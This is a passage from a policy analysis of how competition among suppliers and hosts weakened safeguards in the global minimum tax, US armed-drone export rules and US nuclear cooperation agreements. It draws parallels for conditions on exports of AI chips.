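Governments could escape the dilemma by agreeing on a common floor, a minimum that none of them will go below, but some countries may stay out. The global minimum tax, which more than 135 jurisdictions agreed in 2021, deals with such countries in an unusual way. It applies to multinationals with revenue above €750 million and sets a minimum rate of 15% in each country where they operate.

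Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that does not tax profits. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), by Pascal Saint-Amans, who used to run the OECD's tax work, sets out who can collect the $15 million due under the 15% global minimum tax. The host country can collect it first if it adopts a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the company's home country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If the home country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

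A host country that charges no tax therefore doesn't lower the company's tax bill, because the $15 million goes to another government instead. In terms of the table, a country that drops its limit no longer wins the second factory, so each country has a reason to keep the limit even if others break the agreement.

The United States, where many of the largest multinationals have their headquarters, withdrew its support in January 2025. Congress then drafted a retaliatory measure, section 899, that would have heavily taxed the American income of investors from countries that used the undertaxed profits rule against US companies. Saint-Amans argues that the European Union had a large enough market to apply the rule anyway, but that fear of retaliation stopped it. France and Germany gave way in June 2025, and Congress dropped section 899.

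The result was the "side-by-side" package of January 2026. Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), multinationals headquartered in a qualifying country can opt out of both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. Only the United States qualified at the outset, and other countries may apply in 2027 or 2028. American companies still owe domestic top-up taxes in host countries that charge them.

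Where a host doesn't, they face the US minimum tax of up to 14%, which applies to their foreign income as a whole. Milin and Georges give an example in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief for an American group that campaigns against tax havens. A company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 tax in one and nothing in the other. At a 15% minimum, the global rules would collect $15 on the untaxed profit, while a minimum on the combined $200 would collect only $10. If the first country had charged $30, the combined method would collect nothing, and the profit in the second country would remain untaxed.

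The minimum tax now applies unevenly to American companies, but it has not collapsed. By January 2026, 46 jurisdictions had a domestic top-up tax, including most of those with low or no corporate tax. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, lists the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain among those that had adopted only this part of the system. Saudi Arabia announced after the American exemption that it would follow in January 2027 (Ata, 2026, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*). Ireland, which long attracted companies with a 12.5% rate, expects €5 billion from the higher rate in 2027 (The Irish Times, 2026, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*).

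The package protects these taxes by requiring a host country to apply its top-up tax to all multinationals alike, including those that opted out of the other rules. If a country exempted American companies to attract them, its tax would lose its recognised status.

A less noticed change may do more to revive competition among hosts. Companies can now count certain tax breaks for spending or production in a country as tax paid. These are usually capped at 5.5% of payroll or of the yearly depreciation of buildings and equipment, whichever is larger. If a hypothetical $10 billion data centre depreciated by $2 billion a year, the host could give its owner up to $110 million a year in such tax breaks without triggering a top-up tax anywhere, even if the site employed almost nobody. Nobody has published a full assessment of how much competition this allows, and Saint-Amans regards the change as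 a departure from the tax's original purpose. The OECD has promised to review the whole arrangement by 2029.

### What carries over to AI access

Countries compete for foreign investment from thousands of companies, while recipients of advanced AI compete for access to a handful of suppliers. A company looking for a factory site generally wants fewer rules. An AI supplier, backed by the US government, wants fewer rules for itself but often more for the recipient.

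The evidence on tax and labour therefore applies mainly to recipient conditions, such as model testing, which a government might drop to get chips sooner. It is of little use for predicting what happens to resale bans or inspections. Investment treaties are a better parallel for those, because competing hosts gave up some of their own powers and accepted more obligations to the other side, on terms they could hardly negotiate.

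The finding on mining and oil also applies to AI, with some adjustment. A data centre campus needs a great deal of electricity, and few places can supply a gigawatt quickly. Much like an oil field, that supply is hard to find elsewhere, so a country that has it should feel less pressure to give up its rules than a country that can offer only a willing government. Companies choosing among ordinary sites for smaller data centres can bargain much as manufacturers do.

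A large market protects safeguards less than it did in Vogel's case, where carmakers had cars to sell and wanted Californian buyers. A chip maker with a backlog can sell to someone else, and a developer can delay a model in Europe at the cost of some revenue. This gives governments a reason to soften their AI laws. If chips become plentiful, large markets should again pull standards upward.

If AI follows the pattern in labour standards, safeguards will weaken in practice before they weaken in law. A safety institute could keep its legal mandate while testing fewer models or accepting later access to them.

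The minimum tax worked because other governments could collect what one host waived. Model testing partly works the same way. If Britain tests a model, a country that has stopped testing can still use the findings, provided Britain shares them and the developer doesn't change the model. But if a host waives inspections inside its data centres, no other government can replace them unless the chip supplier's government requires inspections wherever the chips go. American export law can impose that requirement, just as the income inclusion rule lets a company's home country tax profits earned abroad.

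If recipient countries agreed on minimum safeguards among themselves, they would also have to contend with the United States, which won the exemption from the minimum tax. In that dispute, the European Union could at least have taxed American companies' profits. It has less to withhold from a chip maker that already has all the orders it can fill.

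## Armed drones and the loosening of missile export rules

The United States had the strictest export rules for armed drones, and it loosened them in several steps between 2018 and 2026 as its partners bought from China and Turkey. It was a supplier losing business, whereas countries that compete for factories make concessions because companies can build elsewhere. American officials often gave foreign competition as a reason for the changes, but the dates and sales figures only partly support that explanation.

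### A threshold meant for nuclear missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement in which 35 countries limit exports of missiles and drones that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and six other countries founded it in 1987. Members share a list of controlled items and guidelines for selling them, but each member applies these through its own export law, and the regime cannot punish a member that interprets them loosely. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* credits the regime with slowing missile programmes.

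Category I has the strictest export rules and includes complete systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders based these thresholds on the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and the distances of a regional war. Members should have "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever their purpose, and may approve them only on "rare occasions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Category II includes other drones that can fly 300 km, which members have more freedom to export.

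*Missile Technology Control Regime*, the regime's own summary, puts reconnaissance drones in the same class as cruise missiles, so the same rule covers both, although the drones return after a mission. The American MQ-9 Reaper carries about 1,700 kg, far above the regime's payload threshold. China's CH-4 carries about 350 kg and Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 about 150 kg, so both fall below it. The rule therefore restricted the United States most, because it made the biggest drones.

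The presumption of denial determines whether a country can buy, and safeguard conditions apply once a member decides to sell. For a Category I drone, the seller's government must get a binding promise that the buyer will not pass on the drone, or copies of it, without consent. That government must also take responsibility for ensuring that the drone is used only for its stated purpose. US law separately bars buyers of any US military equipment from reselling it without permission.

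### American refusals and Chinese sales

Until 2015, the United States had sold armed Reapers only to Britain. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both close military partners, could not get them. In 2014 the Obama administration turned down Jordan's request for an unarmed version of the older Predator, according to a protest letter from Congressman Duncan Hunter.

China sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Jordan. *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), an inventory kept by the campaign group Drone Wars, lists Saudi orders for two CH-4s and up to five Wing Loongs in 2014, and the Emirates' acquisition of Wing Loongs in 2015. Jordan bought six CH-4s in 2016. Iraq and Egypt, which also had American military support, bought Chinese drones in the same years. The Emirates later used its armed drones in Yemen, Libya and, reportedly, Ethiopia.

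The refusals kept American drones out of these wars, but the combatants used armed drones from other suppliers. Because the United States hadn't supplied them, it had no promises on resale or use to enforce, no spare parts to withhold, and no regular consultations about targets. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, in *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), found that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones after China entered the market. China had in effect removed the condition that mattered most to Washington, its limit on who could buy.

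But the Chinese drones were poor substitutes. Jordan was unhappy with its CH-4s and put them up for sale. A US military report in 2019 suggested that Iraq had only one working CH-4, after crashes and maintenance problems. The Emirates kept asking for Reapers, and Saudi Arabia requested more than 100 of them in the spring of 2025. Both governments evidently valued the American drone much more than the Chinese one, so Washington should have been able to attach strict conditions to its sales. Under the presumption of denial, however, it mostly did not sell the drones at all.

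### Loosening in stages

The United States first tried to change the rule from within the regime. It gave the other members a paper on drone exports in 2017, and in March 2018 it proposed moving drones below a certain speed into Category II while keeping cruise missiles in Category I. The MTCR works by consensus, and the members never agreed, although American officials kept revising the proposal. In April 2018 the Trump administration also replaced the Obama administration's 2015 drone policy with one that let manufacturers sell armed drones directly to foreign governments instead of only through the Pentagon. Supporters of looser rules argued that foreign makers were reducing the American lead.

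On 24 July 2020 the administration unilaterally announced that it would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, so their export would no longer face a presumption of denial. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* named the Predator, the Reaper and the unarmed Global Hawk as examples. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford argued that day in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that the United States was implementing the presumption responsibly, not abandoning it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which is sceptical of the change, lists the reasons for it as growing demand, China's drone sales and help for allies such as South Korea.

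Critics worried more about the precedent than about the Reaper. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could make it easier to loosen controls on conventionally armed missiles later. Every member can now cite the United States as an example of a country interpreting the guidelines to suit itself.

President Biden kept the 2020 policy and added to it with a January 2025 memorandum directing agencies to be more flexible about some Category I exports, including drones, to partners with strong export controls. The White House said this would streamline defence trade and strengthen allied forces and American industry, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*.

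In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further. The State Department said it would review drone sales like fighter jet sales, case by case under its general arms transfer policy. According to Export Compliance Daily, the department expected faster decisions and spoke of "opening new markets for the U.S. UAS [unmanned aerial systems] industry". Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* named the Emirates among the likely customers. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called even this change modest and argued for removing the presumption of denial more thoroughly.

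The 2026 changes mostly covered smaller commercial and dual-use drones, which the Commerce Department controls. A January rule let exporters send some of them to close partners under a licence exception, with notification and reporting duties, according to the Federal Register notice. In August the department raised the flight time at which its national security controls apply from 30 minutes to three hours and tightened the rules for certain countries, mainly those under sanctions or embargo, CPM Defence Network reports in *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). The law firm Steptoe, in *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, gives foreign availability as the reason, meaning that buyers could already get comparable drones elsewhere. The United States also released the United Arab Emirates from missile-related export restrictions that year.

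### Did American sales recover?

The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 69 armed drone sales by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%, or five or six sales. American exports were still rare in the three years after the 2020 change. By comparison, the United States accounted for 42% of all world arms exports in 2021–25, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

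By CNAS's count, Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014, three years before the United States first proposed a looser rule. By 2021 Turkey was the largest supplier. Drone Wars counts 24 countries that have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. CNAS attributes Turkey's success to quick delivery and to good publicity from wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. The United States was loosening its rules in response to Chinese competition that had already begun to decline, and the competitor that replaced China was a NATO ally and a member of the MTCR.

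Turkey, itself a member of the regime, later strained it with its own exports. Its Akinci drone carries about 1,500 kg according to its manufacturer, three times the Category I payload threshold, and Drone Wars records deliveries to Mali, Burkina Faso, Morocco and the Emirates, among others. These can't all be the "rare occasions" on which the regime allows Category I exports. The deliveries to these four countries came after the American reinterpretation of 2020, which fits the critics' warning about precedent, though Turkey had strong commercial reasons to sell anyway.

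Counting drones by the unit gives a very different picture. The United States exported the most military drones in 2022–25, with 7,592, followed by Iran with 6,800, while Turkey exported 381, according to SIPRI figures reported by Dimitratos (2026) for the Greek defence site Onalert. But 95% of the American drones went to Ukraine and 99% of the Iranian ones to Russia, and 97% of the world total were loitering munitions or other one-way weapons. The totals therefore mainly reflect supplies for the war in Ukraine and are a poor guide to the market for reusable drones like the Reaper.

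That market did improve for the United States. The trade publication Shephard, in *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*, puts signed deals for the MQ-9B, a newer version of the Reaper, at $12 billion. The manufacturer, GA-ASI (2026), says close to a dozen nations have it in service or on order, including Britain, Germany, Denmark, Belgium and Poland. Canada and India have also signed contracts, though a trade dispute put India's in doubt. All seven belong to the MTCR, and the United States had already sold Category I drones to Britain, France, Italy and Germany while the presumption of denial was in force. Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably contributed more to these orders than the speed rule did.

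Recovery in the Gulf was much slower. The White House announced a sale of MQ-9Bs to Qatar for nearly $2 billion in May 2025, before the State Department's September change. Drone Wars' November 2026 list shows no armed American drones in Saudi Arabia or the Emirates. The Emirates has received about 20 TB2s and at least two Akincis, and it bought 12% of all Turkish arms exports in 2021–25, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's share in global arms exports rises between 2021-25*. Some customers had already turned to other suppliers by the time the United States gave permission. Turkey's sales often come with pilot training, and sometimes with maintenance centres or joint production, which make it hard for a customer to switch.

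### Two fighter-jet deals

The F-35 is the only Western stealth fighter on the export market, so a buyer that refuses American terms has nothing equivalent to switch to. In two cases the United States held to its terms and lost the sale.

Turkey joined the F-35 programme as a partner in 2002. It planned to buy 100 of the jets, and its factories made hundreds of their parts. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, after failing to reach terms for the American Patriot. The Pentagon feared that running the S-400's radar near F-35s would help Russia learn to detect them, and for two years it warned Turkey that it couldn't have both. The first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, and within a week the White House removed Turkey from the programme. The Pentagon estimated that moving the Turkish production elsewhere cost the United States several hundred million dollars. In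 2025 Turkey still had the Russian missiles and no F-35s.

Turkey had an alternative supplier for air defence and bought from it. The United States responded by withholding a different product, for which it had no rival. A bargaining model that covers only one product would miss this response. This matters for AI because a government that supplies chips also supplies jets, bases and security guarantees.

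The Emirati deal was for 50 F-35s, 18 armed MQ-9Bs and munitions, worth about $23 billion in all. The first Trump administration and the Emirati government signed it on Trump's last day in office in January 2021. The Biden administration paused and reviewed the sale. It wanted assurances about how and where the Emirates would use the jets, and worried that the country's Huawei mobile network could help China track them. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, limits on its sovereignty over operations, and cost. That month it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France, which its air force commander described as an addition to the F-35, not a replacement.

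The United States held to its conditions in both cases, but Turkey kept its S-400s and the Emirates kept Huawei. In the bargaining example, a deal always goes through because each side knows what the other will accept. Here, each buyer either valued what it would have had to give up more than American officials expected, or did not believe the threat until it was too late.

The jets are also an imperfect comparison with drones. The 18 MQ-9Bs in the same Emirati package stalled along with the F-35s, although the Emirates already had Chinese drones and could get Turkish ones. The United States had an unusually strong interest in protecting the F-35, since a leak about its radar signature would endanger every country that flies it. It would probably have been firm even if Europe had offered a rival stealth jet.

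### Checking on weapons after the sale

The State Department checks on weapons that companies sell directly, and the Pentagon checks on those sold between governments through a programme called Golden Sentry. The most sensitive items get enhanced monitoring, which includes storage requirements and regular counts by serial number. Some military drones may be subject to enhanced monitoring, and buyers of American Category I drones must also consult the US government periodically about how they use them.

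The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine. The delay did not mean that the equipment had been stolen, and inspectors can hardly visit a front line, but it did mean that nobody could say promptly where the weapons were.

Checks on how recipients use the equipment are weaker still. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed American military support for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates during the war in Yemen. The Pentagon had administered at least $54.6 billion of that support from 2015 to 2021. The State Department could not show the GAO that it had investigated any possible unauthorised use of the equipment, despite repeated reports of air strikes on civilians. In another 2022 audit, on Central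 America, the GAO recommended that the Pentagon find out whether Golden Sentry gave reasonable assurance that recipients used equipment as intended.

Poor monitoring might matter less if a supplier could rely on its influence over its customers. But Sullivan, Tessman and Li, in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), found that countries receiving more American military aid in 1990–2004 cooperated less with the United States in their foreign policy. One explanation is that Washington gives the most aid to governments whose support it most needs, and those governments know it. This is a correlation, and it concerns aid rather than sales, so it doesn't show that selling Reapers would reduce American influence over the Emirates. It does count against the hope, common among supporters of looser drone rules, that a sale will bring influence by itself.

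### How the bargaining example fares

In the example, a supplier facing a credible rival would drop its most burdensome conditions first, and the drone case fits this reasonably well. Washington gave up the presumption of denial, which could shut buyers out altogether, but formally kept the ban on resale and the duty to consult.

The prediction about payments fits this case badly. If Chinese and Turkish offers had forced the concession, the United States should have been getting less from its customers in other ways. Instead, the Saudi request for Reapers might have been part of a $142 billion arms deal announced in May 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. It seems more likely that the government had come to value exports more and control less. But Biden kept and extended Trump's policy, so the change reflected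 more than one president's taste for arms deals. Most likely, lost sales convinced officials of both parties that refusing sales achieved little, and the Trump administrations, which wanted the exports anyway, acted on this fastest.

Competition among recipients mattered much less, because drones were not scarce. Serbia planned to buy TB2s but cancelled in anger when Turkey delivered some to Serbia's adversary, Kosovo. Turkey could supply both, so neither had to compete by accepting stricter terms.

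The auditors' findings match the prediction that written terms outlast enforcement. They can't show that rival suppliers were the cause, because Washington also valued Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as military partners, and a government can overlook a partner's breaches even without competing suppliers.

Advanced AI chips in 2026 are closer to the F-35 than to the Reaper, because Huawei can supply so few. This suggests the United States could keep its conditions on chip exports if it wanted to. The Emirates would not give up Huawei's mobile network for the F-35, but the Emirati company G42 did remove Huawei equipment from its own systems, which is much cheaper than rebuilding a national network.

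## Civil nuclear agreements and the enrichment ban

Competing suppliers of nuclear reactors agreed on common rules in the 1970s. The United States has usually asked buyers for more than those rules require. Its most demanding condition is a promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two processes that can make material for a bomb. The United Arab Emirates made that promise in 2009. Saudi Arabia refused, but the United States still signed a nuclear agreement with it in July 2026.

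### What a 123 agreement requires

American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country that has no nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets nine conditions for these "123 agreements", and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) lists them. The partner must accept inspections of all its nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. It may not use American exports for military purposes, and it needs American consent to pass them on or to enrich or reprocess any material that comes from the cooperation. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto.

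Enrichment is sensitive because the same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need up to 5% uranium-235, and a bomb typically uses about 90%. An enrichment plant raises this share by removing other atoms. Ignoring losses, it has to remove about 860 of the original 1,000 atoms to reach 5%, 965 to reach 20%, and 992 to reach 90%. A country with a stock of uranium enriched to 20% has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

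Plutonium forms in fuel inside a reactor, and reprocessing extracts it from the spent fuel. India used plutonium in its first nuclear test in 1974. A country that buys its fuel abroad and has no enrichment or reprocessing plants would find it much harder to use a civil reactor to make a bomb.

Ordinary IAEA inspections concentrate on places where a country has declared nuclear material. Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s that a government could run a secret programme elsewhere. The Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors visit more kinds of site, including undeclared ones, and 144 countries have ratified one. In American debate, the "gold standard" means a permanent ban on enrichment and reprocessing, usually with the Additional Protocol as well. Only two of the 26 American civil nuclear agreements in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet it (Menton 2026, *Is the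 U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*).

### Reactor orders in the 1970s

The United States dominated reactor exports in the early 1970s but would not sell enrichment or reprocessing plants. In 1974 it also stopped guaranteeing fuel for new foreign reactors, including planned Brazilian ones, because it had already committed its enrichment capacity. West Germany took the opportunity and agreed in June 1975 to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors, together with enrichment and reprocessing plants. The American company Westinghouse, which was building Brazil's first reactor, could not match that offer. France, another newcomer looking for reactor customers, agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

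This was bidding down by suppliers, and the United States responded in two ways. First, it put pressure on the buyers, with uneven results. South Korea depended on American troops and on American loans for its next reactor, and it cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Pakistan had less to lose and kept its contract until France backed out in 1978. Brazil and West Germany went ahead with their deal.

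The United States also organised the supplier countries. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, France and West Germany, began meeting in London in 1975. France announced in late 1976 that it would sign no more contracts for reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in 1977. In 1978 the members, by then fifteen, published guidelines that required IAEA safeguards on exports and asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling sensitive plants. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including Russia and China.

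The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines set minimum conditions for all its members. A seller who refuses to supply an enrichment plant doesn't lose the reactor order if every other seller refuses too. Members have tightened the conditions twice. Since 1992 a buyer of reactors has had to accept inspections of all its nuclear material, and since 2011 a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should also have the Additional Protocol. But the guidelines are not binding, and powerful members have found ways around them. The United States persuaded the group to exempt India in 2008. China, which joined in 2004, kept selling reactors to Pakistan, saying that an earlier contract covered them.

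### The Emirates' promise

In March 2008 the United Arab Emirates published a policy of buying its reactor fuel abroad. The Bush administration signed a nuclear agreement with the country in January 2009 (Blanchard and Kerr, *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, 2009), and the Obama administration signed the final version that May. Article 7 of the final version (White House, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009) forbids enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the Emirates, even with uranium and machines from other countries. No American partner had accepted such a ban before. The Emirates also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports.

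In return the Emirates got an equal-treatment clause, in which the United States confirmed that their terms would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. The clause is weaker than the one in the bargaining example, where better terms passed automatically to the first customer. If one of those states gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for the details and for talks about changing their own agreement, but any amendment needs both sides' consent.

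The Emirates gave up little, since it had already decided not to make its own fuel. In December 2009 it ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium for about $20 billion. It still needed the American agreement, because the Korean design contained American technology. The United States therefore kept its conditions even though it lost the main contract, much as it can set terms for chips made in Taiwan.

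Washington was less strict outside the Middle East. An agreement with Vietnam that lacked the enrichment ban took effect in 2014, while talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia had stalled because the United States insisted on it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes this to greater worry about proliferation in the Middle East. The Emirati clause was another reason to hold out there, because a concession to Jordan, unlike one to Vietnam, would have given the Emirates grounds to reopen the terms of its own agreement.

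### Saudi Arabia refuses

Talks with Saudi Arabia began in 2009. They repeatedly failed over enrichment, the Additional Protocol and the role of American industry, according to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. Saudi Arabia said it wanted to make its own reactor fuel, and its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that the country would get a nuclear weapon if Iran did.

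Saudi officials pointed out that they could buy reactors elsewhere, and they sought proposals from Russian, Chinese, South Korean, French and American companies. The South Korean alternative was the weakest because its reactor contains American technology and therefore needs American approval. Russia and China could sell their own designs without asking for the enrichment ban or the Additional Protocol.

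The U.S. and Saudi energy ministers signed the nuclear cooperation agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026 (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). It does not ban enrichment. The two governments will spend two years studying whether to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia, and may then agree in writing to do it. A plant with American technology could enrich to 5%, or to 20% after a further study.

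The text does not require the United States to supply such a plant. Under one option, Americans would build and run it and keep Saudi staff away from the machines. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free after ten years to enrich by itself or with another partner, according to Davenport. Two side letters that might confirm this are classified.

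Menton thinks the study may postpone the question, since the kingdom has no power reactor and can buy fuel for less than it would cost to make. President Trump said there would be no enrichment, but the United States has now written down a way to supply enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, something it has never done.

The inspection terms are also looser than the Emirates'. Instead of the Additional Protocol, the IAEA will carry out a separate safeguards agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia. Inspectors can visit sites of American–Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has described these measures as very stringent, but the Arms Control Association reads them as not letting inspectors demand access to an undeclared site. The arrangement should therefore be fairly good at catching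 a diversion of American uranium but poor at finding a secret plant, which the Additional Protocol was designed to do.

### Congress and the Emirati clause

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. Two Democratic senators proposed a resolution to block it, but on 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking it up. Three Republicans sided with the Democrats, and one Democrat was absent after a stroke, according to Zengerle's *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Trump could have vetoed the resolution if both chambers had passed it. The agreement had not taken effect on the day of the vote, but it was expected to do so later in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

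The Saudi agreement may not lead to any reactors soon. The day after the Saudi minister signed it, Trump wrote that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement does not include that condition, but White House officials still insist on it. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, say they will return to the issue. Congress could still attach conditions to individual exports, as it once did for nuclear trade with China.

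By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Emirates had invoked its clause. Menton and the Arms Control Association both say the Emirates could request new terms, but it has good reason to wait. Until the Saudi agreement takes effect, the Emirates can't point to better terms in force. It may also prefer to see whether Saudi Arabia ever gets a plant. The clause does not appear to have deterred the United States from offering Saudi Arabia better terms, perhaps because the United States risked only a negotiation in which it could say no.

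### Does the market decide?

Gheorghe (2019) offers an explanation for much of this history, arguing that buyers win looser terms when sellers compete without a cartel. In Gheorghe's account, great powers generally want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and how well they can control the market depends on the balance of power among them. They control it best when one power dominates, less well when there are two, and worst when there are several. Intense rivalry makes control harder still.

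The dates fit Gheorghe's theory reasonably well. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in 1975, but relations had eased enough for them to work together in London. The suppliers tightened their rules in 1992 and 2011, during American dominance, when the Emirates also accepted its enrichment ban. By 2026 Russia and China led the reactor market and were both at odds with the United States, so under the theory American conditions should be weaker.

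But American terms differed between buyers in the same year, even though those buyers faced the same market structure. In the early 2010s Vietnam avoided a condition that Jordan and Saudi Arabia could not. South Korea gave up its French plant two years before the suppliers published any guidelines, because it needed its American alliance. The technology that suppliers sold in the 1970s also achieved less than the theory might suggest. The first of Brazil's German reactors produced no electricity until 2000, and the German enrichment process never worked commercially. Pakistan made the uranium for its first bombs with centrifuges based on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, though it bought many of the parts from European companies.

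Gheorghe could answer that the theory concerns how many countries get sensitive technology over decades, so a few exceptions don't refute it. That is fair, but then the theory alone can't explain why one country's terms changed in a particular year.

### Why the American terms changed

Supporters of the Saudi agreement, including Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued before the vote that Riyadh would otherwise turn to China. Neither China nor Russia insists on the Additional Protocol or an enrichment ban when it sells a reactor, so competition from them could explain the loss of both conditions. It can't explain the offer to consider an enrichment plant, because neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both have nuclear cooperation agreements with it. Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply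 of fuel, and it would lose fuel sales to a customer that made its own.

The timing also doesn't fit this explanation. Russian and Chinese reactors had been available to Saudi Arabia for years while Washington held to its terms. As a senator, Marco Rubio co-wrote a bill that would have required both the ban and the Additional Protocol in any Saudi agreement, but as secretary of state he recommended an agreement with neither. Risch said in November 2025 that a Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard, and a year later defended one that did not. Party loyalty may explain some of these changes, but no new Chinese offer seems to explain them.

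Saudi Arabia's commercial promises also support this conclusion, because they grew as the conditions loosened. It agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", a list that favours American companies, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a multi-billion-dollar partnership. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House cited the benefit to the domestic nuclear industry in the report that the law required it to submit when it dropped the Additional Protocol. The promises may bring American companies little business, because the list can include foreign companies. India made similar promises, but no American company has sold it a reactor since the two countries completed their agreement in 2008.

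The best evidence that American priorities had changed comes from South Korea. In November 2025 the Trump administration dropped its long opposition to South Korean enrichment, in a joint statement that also covered $350 billion of Korean investment in the United States. South Korea builds its own reactors and was not going to buy Chinese ones, so a rival offer cannot explain the policy change.

Other American aims also contributed. The Biden administration had looked for ways around the Saudi impasse, partly because Riyadh had made nuclear cooperation a condition of normal relations with Israel, according to Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*. Gavito (2026), in *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, connects the deal, and the easing of chip exports to the Emirates in the same month, to an effort to reassure Gulf allies after the war with Iran.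 The war may have hastened the signing, but the Trump administration had told Congress in November 2025, before Iran's 2026 attacks on the Gulf states, that it would not require the Additional Protocol.

Imitation among recipients explains little of the change so far. Saudi Arabia had the Emirates' terms as a model for 17 years and rejected them, and the two countries were not competing for a limited supply of reactors. Saudi Arabia compared itself with Iran, which did enrich uranium. Imitation is more likely to come next. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emirates, and then the next buyer, will want the same relaxation, and a clause in the Emirates' agreement lets it ask for one.

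So the change came mainly from Washington, and rival suppliers made it easier to justify. The United States had been asking for more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group does. The group requires neither an enrichment ban nor the Additional Protocol for a reactor sale, so Russia and China could offer easier terms without breaking any rule. The group's rule on enrichment technology is stricter, and the United States may be the first to test it. That rule requires the Additional Protocol but allows a temporary substitute if the IAEA's board approves it. The administration's public assessment of the Saudi agreement does not address whether the new inspection arrangement would qualify.

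## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and its repeal

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It set a single set of terms for selling AI chips to the whole world, whereas the United States had set its nuclear terms one country at a time. A country could get more chips by accepting more conditions. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and told BIS not to enforce it, so its caps on chip sales never took effect.

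### Three groups of countries

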